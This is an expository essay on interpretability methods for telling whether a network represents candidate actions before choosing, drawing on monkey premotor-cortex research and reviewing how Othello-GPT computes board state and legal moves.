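The reply works only if researchers are limited in how freely they may assemble a role from scattered pieces. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complex. The paper also tests language models with random weights on identifying the right person in sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The untrained models couldn't do the task, but with a complex enough mapping, 100% of interventions on their activations had the effect that an algorithm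 for the task predicts. With the same freedom, a researcher could find candidate moves and their evaluations in a chess network that had learned nothing.

Sutter and colleagues note that requiring the mappings to be linear avoids the problem, but some networks may store information non-linearly, so this restriction could hide real structure. Geiger and colleagues accept that even a very contrived mapping shows that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. They add that a good explanation should help predict what the network does on new inputs. For candidate moves, this means identifying the features and their connections in one set of positions and then checking that they play the same roles in others.

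The objection still holds in part when researchers test for each piece separately, because finding one piece is not evidence for the rest. A network could have features for rejected moves in one place and features for the quality of positions in another, and never combine the two to assess a move. If the pieces connect only for whole groups of moves or through many small adjustments, there may be no identifiable candidate-action feature, even though the network is doing more than reacting. Researchers could then report only which pieces they found and how these connect.

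## Five tests for separating the two

Researchers can use five tests to look for the parts of a candidate move's role one at a time:

1. *Activity without choice.* The feature for an action is active on inputs where the network does something else.
2. *Competition.* Inside the network, support for one action suppresses support for another.
3. *Sensitivity to consequences.* The feature, or whatever reads it, changes when only the outcome of the action changes.
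4. *Selective effect.* Altering the feature changes whether the network takes the action, but not how it represents the situation.
5. *Early influence.* The feature for a later action affects the steps that come before it.

This list combines criteria from separate studies. Several come from neuroscience, where researchers disagree about whether the brain of a monkey that might have to reach for either of two targets prepares one movement or both. The test for selective effect follows from the softmax formula and the definition of a candidate-action feature, not from a published criterion.

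### Activity without choice

Researchers collect inputs on which an action was available but the network chose a different one, and count how often the feature for the available action is active. A candidate-action feature should be active on many of these inputs, and a chosen-action feature on none.

The test separates candidates from chosen actions well, but most predictive state features also pass it. For example, the king-attack feature and legal-move features are often active when the network plays a different move. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) lists evidence that a system explicitly considers alternative courses of action as one of its indicators, and suggests probing the system's activations for it. But a probe could find several moves active at once in a network that evaluates none of them.

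Neuroscientists have applied a similar test to the dorsal premotor cortex, a region that helps prepare reaching movements. Many neurons there have a preferred direction and fire most when a monkey is about to reach that way. In *Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex* (2005), Cisek and Kalaska showed a monkey two possible targets and only later gave a cue that identified the correct one. While the monkey waited, 43% of the direction-sensitive neurons involved in the task fired if either target lay near their preferred direction. Together, the neurons signaled both directions at once. After the cue, the signal for the correct target grew and the other shrank. Their activity also predicted the monkey's choice, even when it chose wrongly.

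The two signals might stand for two possible reaches or for two remembered target locations. Cisek and Kalaska discuss a similar question in their 2010 review, *Neural Mechanisms for Interacting with a World Full of Action Choices*. In tasks where a monkey must reach away from a stimulus, premotor neurons seem to encode the location of the stimulus first and the direction of the reach later. Researchers have often interpreted this as a visual response followed by a motor one. Cisek and Kalaska suggest that the early activity may instead stand for the action most strongly associated with the stimulus, such as reaching toward it. Both interpretations predict the same early activity, just as two interpretations fit the king-attack feature.

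The test is more informative when one region passes and another fails. *Bounded rational decision-making models suggest capacity-limited concurrent motor planning* describes an experiment by Cui and colleagues in which the choice was between an eye movement and a reach. The parietal reach region encoded both possible plans, while dorsal area 5d reflected only the movement eventually selected. Comparing layers of a network in this way could show where it stops representing the rejected actions, but not whether anything had evaluated them.

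### Competition

To test for competition, researchers strengthen the feature for action A and measure the feature for action B in a later layer. If the two actions compete, B's feature should weaken. Features that describe the situation are less likely to weaken each other, since the king and queen can both be under attack at once. The measurement has to come before the output, because the softmax makes probabilities trade off in every network.

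*Dorsal premotor cortex is involved in switching motor plans* (2012) sets out a criterion that needs no intervention. If neurons take part in a competition between possible reaches, a target's value should affect their activity when there are two targets but not when there is only one. Pastor-Bernier and Cisek had confirmed both predictions in an experiment the year before, and found the strongest competition between the targets furthest apart. Neurons that only described the reward would have responded to its size in both cases. In a network, researchers could improve the outcome of a move when it is the only legal one and again when there is a strong alternative, and see whether the feature for that move changes only in the second case.

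Some networks have a mechanism that seems built for competition. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes one in a Sokoban network, where a strong plan for a box deletes competing plans. But suppression can also have trivial causes. Many networks rescale their activations, so enlarging one feature shrinks the others. If the activations for a square have length 10 and an edit adds a perpendicular direction of length 5, the new length is about 11.2. Rescaling to the original length then weakens every unrelated feature by about 11%. Researchers can control for this by adding a random direction of the same length and checking that it weakens B's feature less than the original edit did. A sparse autoencoder that allows only a fixed number of active features can also make features appear to compete, because each feature that becomes active displaces another.

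Descriptions of the situation can compete too. Cisek and Kalaska point out that their kind of model for choosing actions is functionally equivalent to a standard model of visual attention. In both, representations suppress one another while other influences bias the outcome. If a chess network's representation of an urgent threat suppressed its representation of a less urgent one, the network could pass the test without representing any moves.

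A network can also choose between candidates without competition. It could evaluate each move separately and compare them only at the output stage, so weakening one candidate would not affect the features for the others. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence against candidate-action features.

### Sensitivity to consequences

This test uses pairs of inputs that differ as little as possible except in where an action leads. In the earlier example, a king can escape an attack by moving into the corner. The king would be safe there in one position, but in the other a distant enemy bishop covers its next escape square, so the move loses to checkmate. In both positions the king is under attack and the move is legal, so neither the king-attack feature nor the legal-move feature should change.

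A candidate-action feature might not change either, because a later layer may evaluate the action, as in the network imagined earlier. Researchers therefore have to examine both the feature and the components that read it.

Changing the outcome requires changing the input, and some features will describe what changed. A feature for "a bishop covers the square next to the corner" would respond to this pair without representing the king move. One remedy is to produce the same outcome in several ways, for example with a bishop in one pair and a knight in another, and to include input changes of similar size that don't affect the outcome. A feature that evaluates the move should track the outcome across all these pairs, unlike a feature for the bishop.

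*Dorsal premotor cortex is involved in switching motor plans* included a control of this sort. The border around each target indicated how much juice the monkey could expect for reaching it. A thick border meant 1.5 drops on average, no border meant 2, and a thin border meant 2.5. Because the most eye-catching target earned the least juice, a neuron that responded to border thickness would have ranked the targets differently from one that responded to their value.

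A chosen-action feature can also pass this test. If the bishop makes the network block the attack instead of moving the king, a feature that records the selected move will switch too. Researchers can rule this out by using pairs of positions where the network makes the same choice. For example, it might block the attack in both positions, while the rejected king move is bad in the first and disastrous in the second.

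A feature for "the corner is safe" is harder to rule out. It responds to every change that makes the corner safe or unsafe, even when the network plays another move. But it describes a square, and the network may use it for several things besides assessing the king move.

### Selective effect

Editing a feature that stands for one action should affect that action without changing how the network represents the situation, while editing a feature that describes a fact about the situation should affect every action for which that fact matters.

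Suppose an enemy knight attacks the queen and there are only three legal moves. Move A brings the queen to safety, B captures the knight, and C wins a pawn elsewhere but leaves the queen to be captured. The network gives them logits of 2.0, 1.5 and −1.0. Two edits each make A less likely. One weakens a candidate feature for A enough to lower A's logit by 2. The other removes a feature for the threat to the queen, so that moving the queen seems less useful and ignoring the knight seems less harmful.

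| | Logits of A, B, C | Probabilities of A, B, C | Odds of B against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.0, 1.5, −1.0 | 0.60, 0.37, 0.03 | 12.2 to 1 |
| Weaken the candidate feature for A | 0.0, 1.5, −1.0 | 0.17, 0.77, 0.06 | 12.2 to 1 |
| Remove the threat feature | 0.5, 1.5, 1.0 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 1.6 to 1 |

A's probability falls by about the same amount in both cases, so it cannot tell the edits apart. B's probability is also misleading. It roughly doubles when the candidate feature for A is weaker, although nothing about B has changed. The odds of B against C are more useful because A's logit drops out of them:

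$$\frac{p(B)}{p(C)} = \frac{e^{z_B}}{e^{z_C}} = e^{z_B - z_C}.$$

An edit that changes only A's logit leaves these odds at $e^{2.5}$, or 12.2 to 1. Removing the threat raises C's logit by 2 while B's stays the same, and the odds fall to $e^{0.5}$, or 1.6 to 1.

Constant odds alone are weak evidence, however. Removing a feature that merely adds 2 to A's logit produces exactly the same numbers as removing the candidate feature, even if nothing in the network ever assesses A. Removing a chosen-action feature could also produce them, as could removing a description that matters for only one move, such as "the corner is safe".

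A real candidate can also fail to keep the odds constant. Suppose the features for A and B suppress each other because both moves respond to the same threat, while C is not part of this competition. Weakening A then reduces the suppression of B, whose logit rises from 1.5 to 2.0. The logits become 0.0, 2.0 and −1.0, and the odds of B against C rise to 20.1 to 1. A researcher who expected constant odds would wrongly reject the feature because it takes part in a comparison. If A had suppressed B and C equally, both logits would have risen by the same amount and the odds would have stayed the same.

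For these reasons, researchers should also use probes after each edit to check whether later layers still represent the attack on the queen, the positions of the pieces and anything else that bears on the choice. If the probe results stay the same and only A's prospects change, the feature probably doesn't describe the situation. The edits to the maze-solving network would have failed this check if they made later layers represent the cheese in the wrong place.

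The size of the edit also matters. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) describes experiments in which half a second of electrical stimulation to a macaque's motor or premotor cortex produced a whole action, with the limb ending in the same posture wherever it started. This shows that the stimulated tissue can cause the action, but stimulating tissue that only carries out decisions made elsewhere could have the same effect. A very large edit to a network has the same weakness. Copying a feature's strength from another real input keeps the edit within the range that later layers normally receive.

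### Early influence

If a network is working toward a later action, its representation of that action should affect what it does beforehand. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) formalizes this as a two-part criterion for a language model that is about to write the token $y_n$ and may be planning for a later token $y_m$. The same sparse-autoencoder feature must satisfy both parts.

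One part is *future-token encoding*. The researchers pass $W_\ell[f]$, the direction of feature $f$ in layer $\ell$, through the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn activations into a logit for every token. The feature encodes the future token $y_m$ if $y_m$ is among the $K$ tokens with the highest logits. The other part is *precursor influence*. The researchers suppress the feature and look for changes in the next token and in the tokens between it and $y_m$. If only $y_m$ changed, there would be no sign that the model had been preparing for it.

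In chess, a network might be about to play a rook move that prepares a bishop sacrifice two moves later. If a feature for the sacrifice influences the choice of the rook move, suppressing that feature should make the rook move less likely. But suppressing a feature for "the enemy king is exposed" could have the same effect, since an exposed king is a reason for both moves. Similarly, a feature for the topic of cooking might give "oven" a high score and also influence the words before it. A stricter test keeps the situation the same and replaces the feature for one later action with the feature for another. The earlier steps should then change to suit the new action, which a shared cause wouldn't explain.

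A network that follows a single fixed plan passes even this version of the test, because the criterion doesn't require an alternative action. Passing can show that the network already represents a later action, but not that it compared that action with any other.

A network may also represent a later action without that representation affecting the current step. People perform sequences of movements faster when they can see what comes next, which indicates that they plan the next movement while making the current one. *Future movement plans interact in sequential arm movements* discusses how the brain might do this without interference, and cites a proposal that monkeys prepare the next reach along directions of neural activity perpendicular to those that control the current one. A network organised like this could hold a plan for later that a test of early influence would miss.

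### What averages can hide

Averaging over many inputs can easily make tests of activity without choice go wrong. Suppose a network represents only move A, with strength 1, in half of a set of positions, and only move B, with strength 1, in the other half. Each feature's average strength is 0.5, the same as in a network that represents both moves with strength 0.5 in every position. Researchers can tell the two networks apart by multiplying the two strengths in each position before averaging. The result is 0 for the network that represents one move at a time and 0.25 for the network that represents both.

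The dispute about premotor cortex largely concerns this problem. The early studies recorded from single electrodes and averaged over many trials, so they could not show the activity of a large group of neurons on any one trial. Cisek and Kalaska recognised that a monkey might guess one target and switch if the cue contradicted it, and they devised a control for this. For each neuron, they took the trials on which the two targets lay along its preferred axis and counted how often it was more active than its median when the targets lay at right angles to that axis. The figure would be about 50% if the monkey planned one reach at random, and closer to 100% if it planned both.

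Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018), in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, applied this analysis to two other monkeys and also got a result suggesting two plans. They then tested the analysis on simulated data in which every trial contained only one plan. When the simulated monkey guessed at random, the figure was close to 50%, as it should have been. When the simulated monkey nearly always planned a reach to the same target, the analysis wrongly indicated two plans.

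The error arises because a neuron that prefers the favourite target is active on almost every trial, including those where the cue later selects the other target. Neurons that prefer the neglected target should lower the figure again but apparently don't, probably because the analysis assigns each neuron's preferred axis using activity from the two-target trials themselves.

Dekleva and colleagues avoided averaging by recording from more than 100 neurons at once. They compared the activity at each moment with the patterns they had recorded when only one target appeared, and gave it one score for its closeness to each of the two possible reaches. An index from 0 to 1 was high only if both scores were high:

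| Share of activity with an index above 0.2 | Monkey C | Monkey M |
|---|---|---|
| One target | 3% | 1% |
| Two targets, simulated with two plans at once | 84% | 87% |
| Two targets, real recordings | 6% | 3% |

The real two-target trials looked much more like trials with a single plan. The monkeys also had the strong preferences that made the averaged analysis misleading. In one session, 88% of the early activity on left-right trials indicated a plan to reach right, and the monkey reached right on 11 of its 16 free-choice trials.

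Premotor cortex may still hold two plans at once in other tasks. Dekleva and colleagues note that their task required no memorisation and set loose time limits, so their monkeys may have adopted a simpler strategy than those in earlier studies. *Complementary encoding of priors in monkey frontoparietal network supports a dual process* argues that the task gave the monkeys little reason to plan both reaches, because both targets reappeared before the movement. Its own experiment varied how likely each of two goals was. If a monkey picked one goal at random on each trial, the activity of neurons with opposite preferences should be negatively correlated, with one more active when the other was less active. This correlation weakened as the goals became equally likely, which suggests that the neurons represented both goals together. Activity before the final cue also barely predicted which of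 two equally likely goals the monkey would choose.

These correlations measure the joint activity that simple averages discard, though they don't reveal the plan on any one trial. The paper concludes that whether the brain represents one goal or two may depend on the animal's strategy. It also reports two groups of neurons in the same regions. One group responded when its preferred direction was among the options, and the other responded only when its preferred direction was the more likely one.

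Evidence from behaviour is just as disputed. When people have to start reaching before they know which of two targets is correct, they often aim between them, as if averaging two plans. *Motor planning under uncertainty* describes an experiment with an obstacle placed so that averaging would bend the reach one way and a single plan suited to the uncertainty would bend it the other. People's reaches bent the way the single plan predicted. But *Action planning and control under uncertainty emerge through a desirability-driven competition* argues that theories with only one plan cannot explain why reaches aimed between the targets take longer to start.

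Newer recordings haven't settled the matter. Arakeri, Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Shapes Neural Dynamics in Motor Cortex During Reaching*, found that premotor activity before left and right reaches became more similar as a monkey grew less certain of the target. They averaged over trials, so the result could mean that the monkey formed a weaker plan each time, or that it formed a full plan on some trials and none on others. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* nevertheless states that dorsal premotor cortex can hold several potential reaches at once.

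In a network, researchers can avoid this problem by checking whether the features for two actions are active together on the same input. This is much easier than in a monkey, because they can record every unit without noise and run the same input as often as they like. They should also check that both features are active at the same layer. A network might represent one move in layer 5 and replace it with another in layer 10, much as a monkey might guess and then switch. An average over both layers would then show two moves even though no single layer represented both.

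Probes can create a similar problem. In *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, Kaufman and colleagues decoded monkeys' choices on single trials and found apparent changes of mind and moments of indecision that averaging would have hidden. But their decoder placed each moment on a single scale from left to right, so a value in the middle could mean either no plan or two equally strong ones. A probe whose probabilities must sum to one across all moves has the same limitation. Using a separate probe for each move avoids it, as the two scores did for Dekleva and colleagues.

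Kaufman and colleagues trained their decoder only on trials with one accessible target and then applied it to free choices. The chess equivalent would be to train probes on positions with a single legal move. But in those positions the chosen move is always the legal one, so the probes might learn to detect legal moves and then find several "candidates" in every other position.

### Combining the tests

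Activity without choice is the easiest test to run because it needs only recordings, but it is among the weakest. Checking the odds after an edit is almost as easy and rules out many features that describe the situation, but it doesn't rule out features that only write to one logit. Researchers can use both tests to discard features before building the carefully matched inputs that a test of consequences requires.

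In a stronger experiment, researchers amplify the same feature in two positions that differ only in the outcome of the move. In the imagined network with the corner move, doubling the candidate feature's strength from 1 to 2 raises its contribution from 2 to 4 when the corner is safe, but lowers it from −3 to −6 when the move allows checkmate. By contrast, amplifying a feature that writes to the logit, or one that stores the move's value, makes the move more likely in both positions. Amplifying a feature for "the corner is safe" would also make the king move more likely in both, because it would give later layers false information about the dangerous position.

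The table shows which simple versions of each feature would pass:

| Feature | Active when the network rejects the move | Changes with the outcome, in itself or in what reads it | Edit leaves the odds between other moves constant | Effect of the edit depends on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to a piece | Yes | No | No | Not usually |
| Legal move, used only as a filter | Yes | No | Yes | No |
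| Chosen action | No | Yes, if the choice changes | Yes | No |
| Fixed addition to one logit | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Stored value of a move | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Candidate action | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it suppresses its rivals unequally | Yes |

A stored value passes the first three of these checks, so passing all three would not show that the network represents a move before assessing it. The last column separates the two if researchers repeat the experiment with many pairs. The same edit can have different effects in two positions because a later layer has reached its limit in one of them, so the comparison also needs pairs in which the position changes but the outcome of the move does not.

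The competition test is more convincing when combined with the consequences test. Suppose researchers make move A worse without changing anything relevant to move B. The network chooses B both before and after the change, but the feature for B grows stronger. A feature that only described B's merits or recorded the choice should not change. For actions several steps ahead, the same experiment requires an input that activates features for two later actions together. If making one action worse strengthens the feature for the other and changes the network's current step, the network is probably comparing the two before it acts.

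## How Othello-GPT works out which moves are legal

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. It has features for individual legal moves, and several are usually active at once, as they would be if they stood for candidate moves. Applying the five tests to these features requires knowing how the network computes them, which researchers have largely worked out.

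### The rules of Othello

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs of their own colour on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one enemy disc between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour, along a row, column or diagonal. Every trapped disc then changes colour. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four centre squares, so it lasts at most 60 moves. A player who can't trap any discs has to pass. The player with more discs at the end wins.

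Each square has a letter for its row and a number for its column. Suppose that part of row D looks like this, and that no other line matters:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 | D6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Black's move | empty | empty | white | white | black | empty |
| After Black plays D2 | empty | black | black | black | black | empty |

Black can play D2 because this traps the white discs on D3 and D4 between the new disc and the black disc on D5. Black can't play D1, which traps nothing, or D3, which already has a disc. D6 is also illegal for Black, but White could play there and trap the black disc on D5.

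In general, a move on square $s$ is legal if $s$ is empty and, in at least one direction $d$, there is a run of $k$ enemy discs followed by one of the player's own:

$$\text{legal}(s) = \text{empty}(s) \wedge \bigvee_{d,\,k \geq 1} \big[\text{theirs}(s+d) \wedge \dots \wedge \text{theirs}(s+kd) \wedge \text{mine}(s+(k+1)d)\big].$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and", while $\bigvee$ means that at least one of the bracketed patterns must be present. For D2, the pattern runs to the right with $k = 2$. A corner square has 18 possible patterns, six along each of its three lines. A network that already represents the board can therefore find the legal moves by recognising fixed patterns.

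Working out the state of the board is harder. A disc can change colour many times, and one move can flip discs several squares away, so the owner of a square depends on the order of the moves.

### A network trained on lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. The network receives a list of the moves so far, without a board, colours or rules, and outputs a probability for each possible next move. The moves in the training games were random choices among the legal ones, so the network does best by giving every legal move the same probability.

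The network has eight layers and about 25 million parameters, and computes 512 activations for each move in the list. Each attention step has eight *heads*, parts that separately move information between positions. On new games, the network's most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

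Small probabilities of illegal moves can add up over a whole game. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) had Othello-GPT generate 1,000 games by sampling each move from its output probabilities. Every move was legal in 885 of the games.

Othello-GPT can't follow a whole game by updating the board after every move, as a person would. Each layer of a transformer can use only what earlier layers computed about previous moves, so, as Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) point out in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, this method would take as many layers as there are moves. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it must work out the current board in some other way.

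### From recent moves to the contents of the board

He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an overview of the computation in a smaller network that they trained on the same task. It has six layers, numbered 0 to 5, and 1.2 million parameters. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention step and each MLP, so the features show what each step adds to the residual stream:

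| Part of the network | What many of its features describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | The latest move | "current move at g-3" |
| Layers 1 to 4 | The contents of the board | "e-2 is own piece" |
| Attention in layer 5 | Empty squares | "c-3 is empty" |
| MLP in layer 5 | Legal moves | "b-3 is legal" |

The stages overlap. Features for the latest move also appear in the MLPs of layers 1 to 3, and some features in layer 0 already include a consequence of the move, such as flipping the disc above the square just played.

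A feature's information may also be available in an earlier layer than the one this table lists. In Li and colleagues' larger network (layers 0 to 7), probes can identify the empty squares almost immediately. A square stays occupied once someone plays on it, so the network only has to check whether the square is in the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues found that attention in layer 0 does this. They calculated what the heads write when they copy a move to later positions, and compared it with the direction for "this square is empty". The average cosine similarity across the 60 squares was −0.862, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. A probe distinguished empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before this attention step and 98.9% after it. The late features for empty squares in He and colleagues' network may therefore repeat information from earlier layers, close to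 where the last MLP uses it.

Ownership takes longer to compute, and researchers at first misunderstood how the network represents it. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, but the probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer. A small neural network did much better as a probe, and its error rate fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh. This seemed to show that the network represented the board non-linearly.

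In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda found a simpler explanation after noticing neurons that were active on every other move. The network represents each disc as "mine" or "theirs" from the point of view of the player about to move. For example, neuron 1393 in layer 5 responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. Because the players alternate, D1 and E2 held the same combination of "mine" and "theirs" each time.

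A little arithmetic explains why the first linear probes failed. Let $c$ be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, let $o$ be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let $t$ be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Then

$$c = t \cdot o.$$

A direction that encodes $o$ matches the colour when Black is to move but has the wrong sign when White is to move. A linear probe can't recover the colour because it can add $t$ and $o$ but can't multiply them, whereas the small neural network could recover it.

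Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty". Accuracy rose from 90.9% at layer 0 to 98.3% at layer 3 and 99.4% at layer 5, whereas linear probes for colour never got above about 75%. Editing this representation changes which moves the network predicts, which shows that the network uses it. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for a second linear copy of the board after layer 5. They removed the directions that their probe used and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is no better than chance.

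The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues' probes for these discs had an F1 score of 75% at layer 0 and 97% at layer 5. F1 is high only if a probe finds most of the flipped discs and wrongly flags few others. Cao and colleagues tested whether the representation of a disc changes when the rules require it. They took 1,000 positions in which the next move flipped exactly one disc, and replaced that move with another legal move that didn't flip it. The probe's score for "mine" minus its score for "theirs" on that disc differed by 14.0 logits between the two versions. The versions were identical up to that move, so the move must have caused the difference.

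### One neuron's rule in full

The network seems to work out who owns each disc by combining many local rules, each of which is sometimes wrong. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces one of these rules, starting from an early move in a single game. After layer 0, a probe gave the disc on C4 roughly equal chances of being "mine" and "theirs". After layer 1, it correctly favoured "theirs", and neuron 421 in that layer was responsible for about 37% of the change.

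When this neuron is active, it pushes the representations of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". It was active in this game mainly because the latest move was A4, at the top of the same column. The player who just moved is the opponent of the player about to move, so any discs the move flipped are now "theirs".

A move on A4 doesn't always flip the discs below it, however. The discs it traps may lie along the row or a diagonal instead. In a set of 50 games, B4 or C4 was not "theirs" after the move on A4 in 13 cases. In six of these, at least one of the two squares was empty, and the neuron stayed inactive in exactly those six games. In the other seven, at least one of the two discs was "mine", but the neuron was active anyway. The rule that fits all 50 games is:

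*If the latest move is A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs".*

The rule depends only on whether the squares are occupied, which the network can compute in its first attention step. Neuron 377 in layer 0 checks B4. If A4 is played before B4, neuron 377 becomes active and blocks neuron 421. If B4 has already been played, three attention heads send neuron 377 a strong negative signal that keeps it inactive. The note doesn't trace how the network checks C4.

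In the seven games where the rule gave the wrong answer, later layers corrected it, and the probe's output settled on the right owner somewhere between layers 1 and 4. Even in the first game, the rule explained only 20–25% of the change in C4, because signals other than the move on A4 also help activate the neuron. The next two neurons, which respond to similar conditions, supplied about another 30% of the MLP's direct contribution. The note suggests that the network reconstructs the board from very many such rules, but it examined only this one closely. If so, this part of the network resembles the "giant bag of heuristics" that NicholasKees and janus thought transformers might use.

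He et al. describe a similar step in their smaller network. A feature in the MLP of layer 1 indicated that a disc had just changed colour. Its three largest contributors were attention features for three consecutive moves on one line. The MLP evidently combined them with a logical AND, since a disc flips only if it is in a run with one of the other player's discs at each end.

### From the board to legal moves

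Once the network has represented the board, it can detect the patterns that make moves legal. For example, the input weights of neuron 1393, which led Nanda to the "mine or theirs" code, match the pattern "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", with columns numbered from 0. These squares lie on a diagonal, so the pattern makes C0 a legal move. In the formula above, this pattern is a single bracket with $k = 1$, combined with the condition that C0 is empty.

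Singh and colleagues searched for such neurons automatically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, to predict the neuron's activity from who owned each square, which move was the latest and which discs it had flipped. Each path through a tree that ends in high activity gives a list of conditions joined by "and". The neuron's full description joins these lists by "or", so it has the same form as the rule for legal moves.

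The decision trees were trained on 6,000 games and limited to four tests in a row. They explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Longer patterns need more tests, so the method probably misses some neurons that follow rules. Neurons for legal moves were concentrated in layers 5 and 6. When the researchers replaced the well-explained neurons in whole layers with the predictions of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons reduced accuracy sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

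A more specific experiment tested whether the neurons do what their trees describe. For each of the 60 squares, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one on a diagonal and one in a row or column. They ablated the neurons that their trees linked to one pattern, and measured the effect in positions that contained only that pattern or only the other. The table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4-by-4 area:

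| Effect on the legal move | Positions with the matching pattern | Positions with the other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Average fall in probability | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

The neurons clearly matter more for the patterns they detect. But in about two thirds of the matching cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so the network must have other ways to detect that it is legal. In some positions, a third pattern may also have made the move legal, since the researchers excluded only the comparison pattern. The effect was less specific on the 12 squares around the starting discs, where the neurons' functions seem to overlap more.

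In He and colleagues' network, some features indicate that a move is legal without specifying which line makes it legal. Feature 733 in the layer 5 MLP means "b-3 is legal" and, when active, adds directly to the logit for b-3. Layer 5 is the last layer of this network, so no later layer can process the feature before it reaches the output stage. The eight-layer network, however, has layers 6 and 7 after its legal-move neurons in layer 5.

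The network sometimes finds the legal moves before it has worked out the whole board. Nanda and colleagues recorded the first layer where a probe got all 64 squares right and the first layer where the logit lens ranked all the legal moves above the illegal ones. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common toward the end of the game. It still happened when the researchers required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that made the moves legal. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal, so the network may use simpler rules, such as checking whether an empty square has discs around it. It also still uses the board, since editing its internal representation of the board late in the game changes its predictions.

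### Othello on a smaller board

Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, studied a six-layer network trained on about 5.7 million random games on a 6-by-6 board. In a position with $k$ legal moves, 99.62% of the network's top $k$ predictions were legal on average. This network also encodes each square as "mine", "opponent" or "empty". Linear probes for these labels rose from 79.0% accuracy at layer 0 to 98.0% at layer 4, then fell to 96.8% at layer 5, while probes for colour reached only 75.5%.

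Zhang also trained transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input, so their features describe what the MLP computes. Zhang then used decision trees to predict when each feature was active from about 700 facts about the board and the moves so far. The trees predicted 58.1% of the features in layer 0 almost perfectly (F1 above 0.99), but only 1.8% of those in layer 5. Zhang's explanation is that early features represent simple facts, whereas deciding which moves are legal requires checking several directions on the board at once.

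Two facts reduce the apparent conflict between this result and Singh and colleagues' finding that rule-like neurons are concentrated late in the network. First, layer 5 is the last layer of Zhang's network, and Singh and colleagues left the last layer out of their replacement experiments because simple rules didn't explain it well. Second, the strict threshold exaggerates the decline. With a threshold of 0.90, the share of features that trees can predict falls from 85% in layer 0 to 49% in layer 3, then rises to 71% in layer 5. Many late features therefore follow rules approximately, although Zhang notes that the trees are often too deep for a person to understand.

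Two of Zhang's interventions show how early-layer features about moves affect the model's predictions. In the first, Zhang swapped two layer-0 features, "the latest move is 32" and "the latest move is 18" (the numbers stand for squares). The total probability of the two moves that were legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the one move that was legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. In the second, Zhang turned off a layer-2 feature for "square 16 is not in the list", meaning the square is empty. The probability of playing on square 16 fell by more than 90% at all 14 steps where that move was legal. These effects are large, but all of Zhang's main interventions used the same game.

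### Whether a move that has been played was legal

Cao and colleagues asked whether the network registers that a move already in its input broke the rules. They distinguished three kinds of illegal move: those onto an occupied square, like D3 in the earlier example; those onto an empty square that trap nothing, like D1; and those that would have been legal if it were the other player's turn, like D6.

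One experiment used positions from 800 games and replaced the real move with an illegal one of each of three kinds, so that the versions differed only in the last token. Linear probes then classified the move from the activations after layer 5 at that token. On new games, a probe that separated legal from illegal moves was right 89.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Another probe, which classified moves as legal or as one of the three illegal kinds, had 77.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. It was worst at recognising moves onto occupied squares.

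As a control, Cao and colleagues used the probe's scores to compare two legal moves from the same position. The AUROC was 0.49, about chance, so the probe wasn't just detecting that they had replaced the original move. They also built a detector that needs no labelled examples and uses the distance between the activations for consecutive moves, which tends to be shorter than usual around an illegal move. Its AUROC was about 0.68 with activations and about 0.75 with sparse-autoencoder features.

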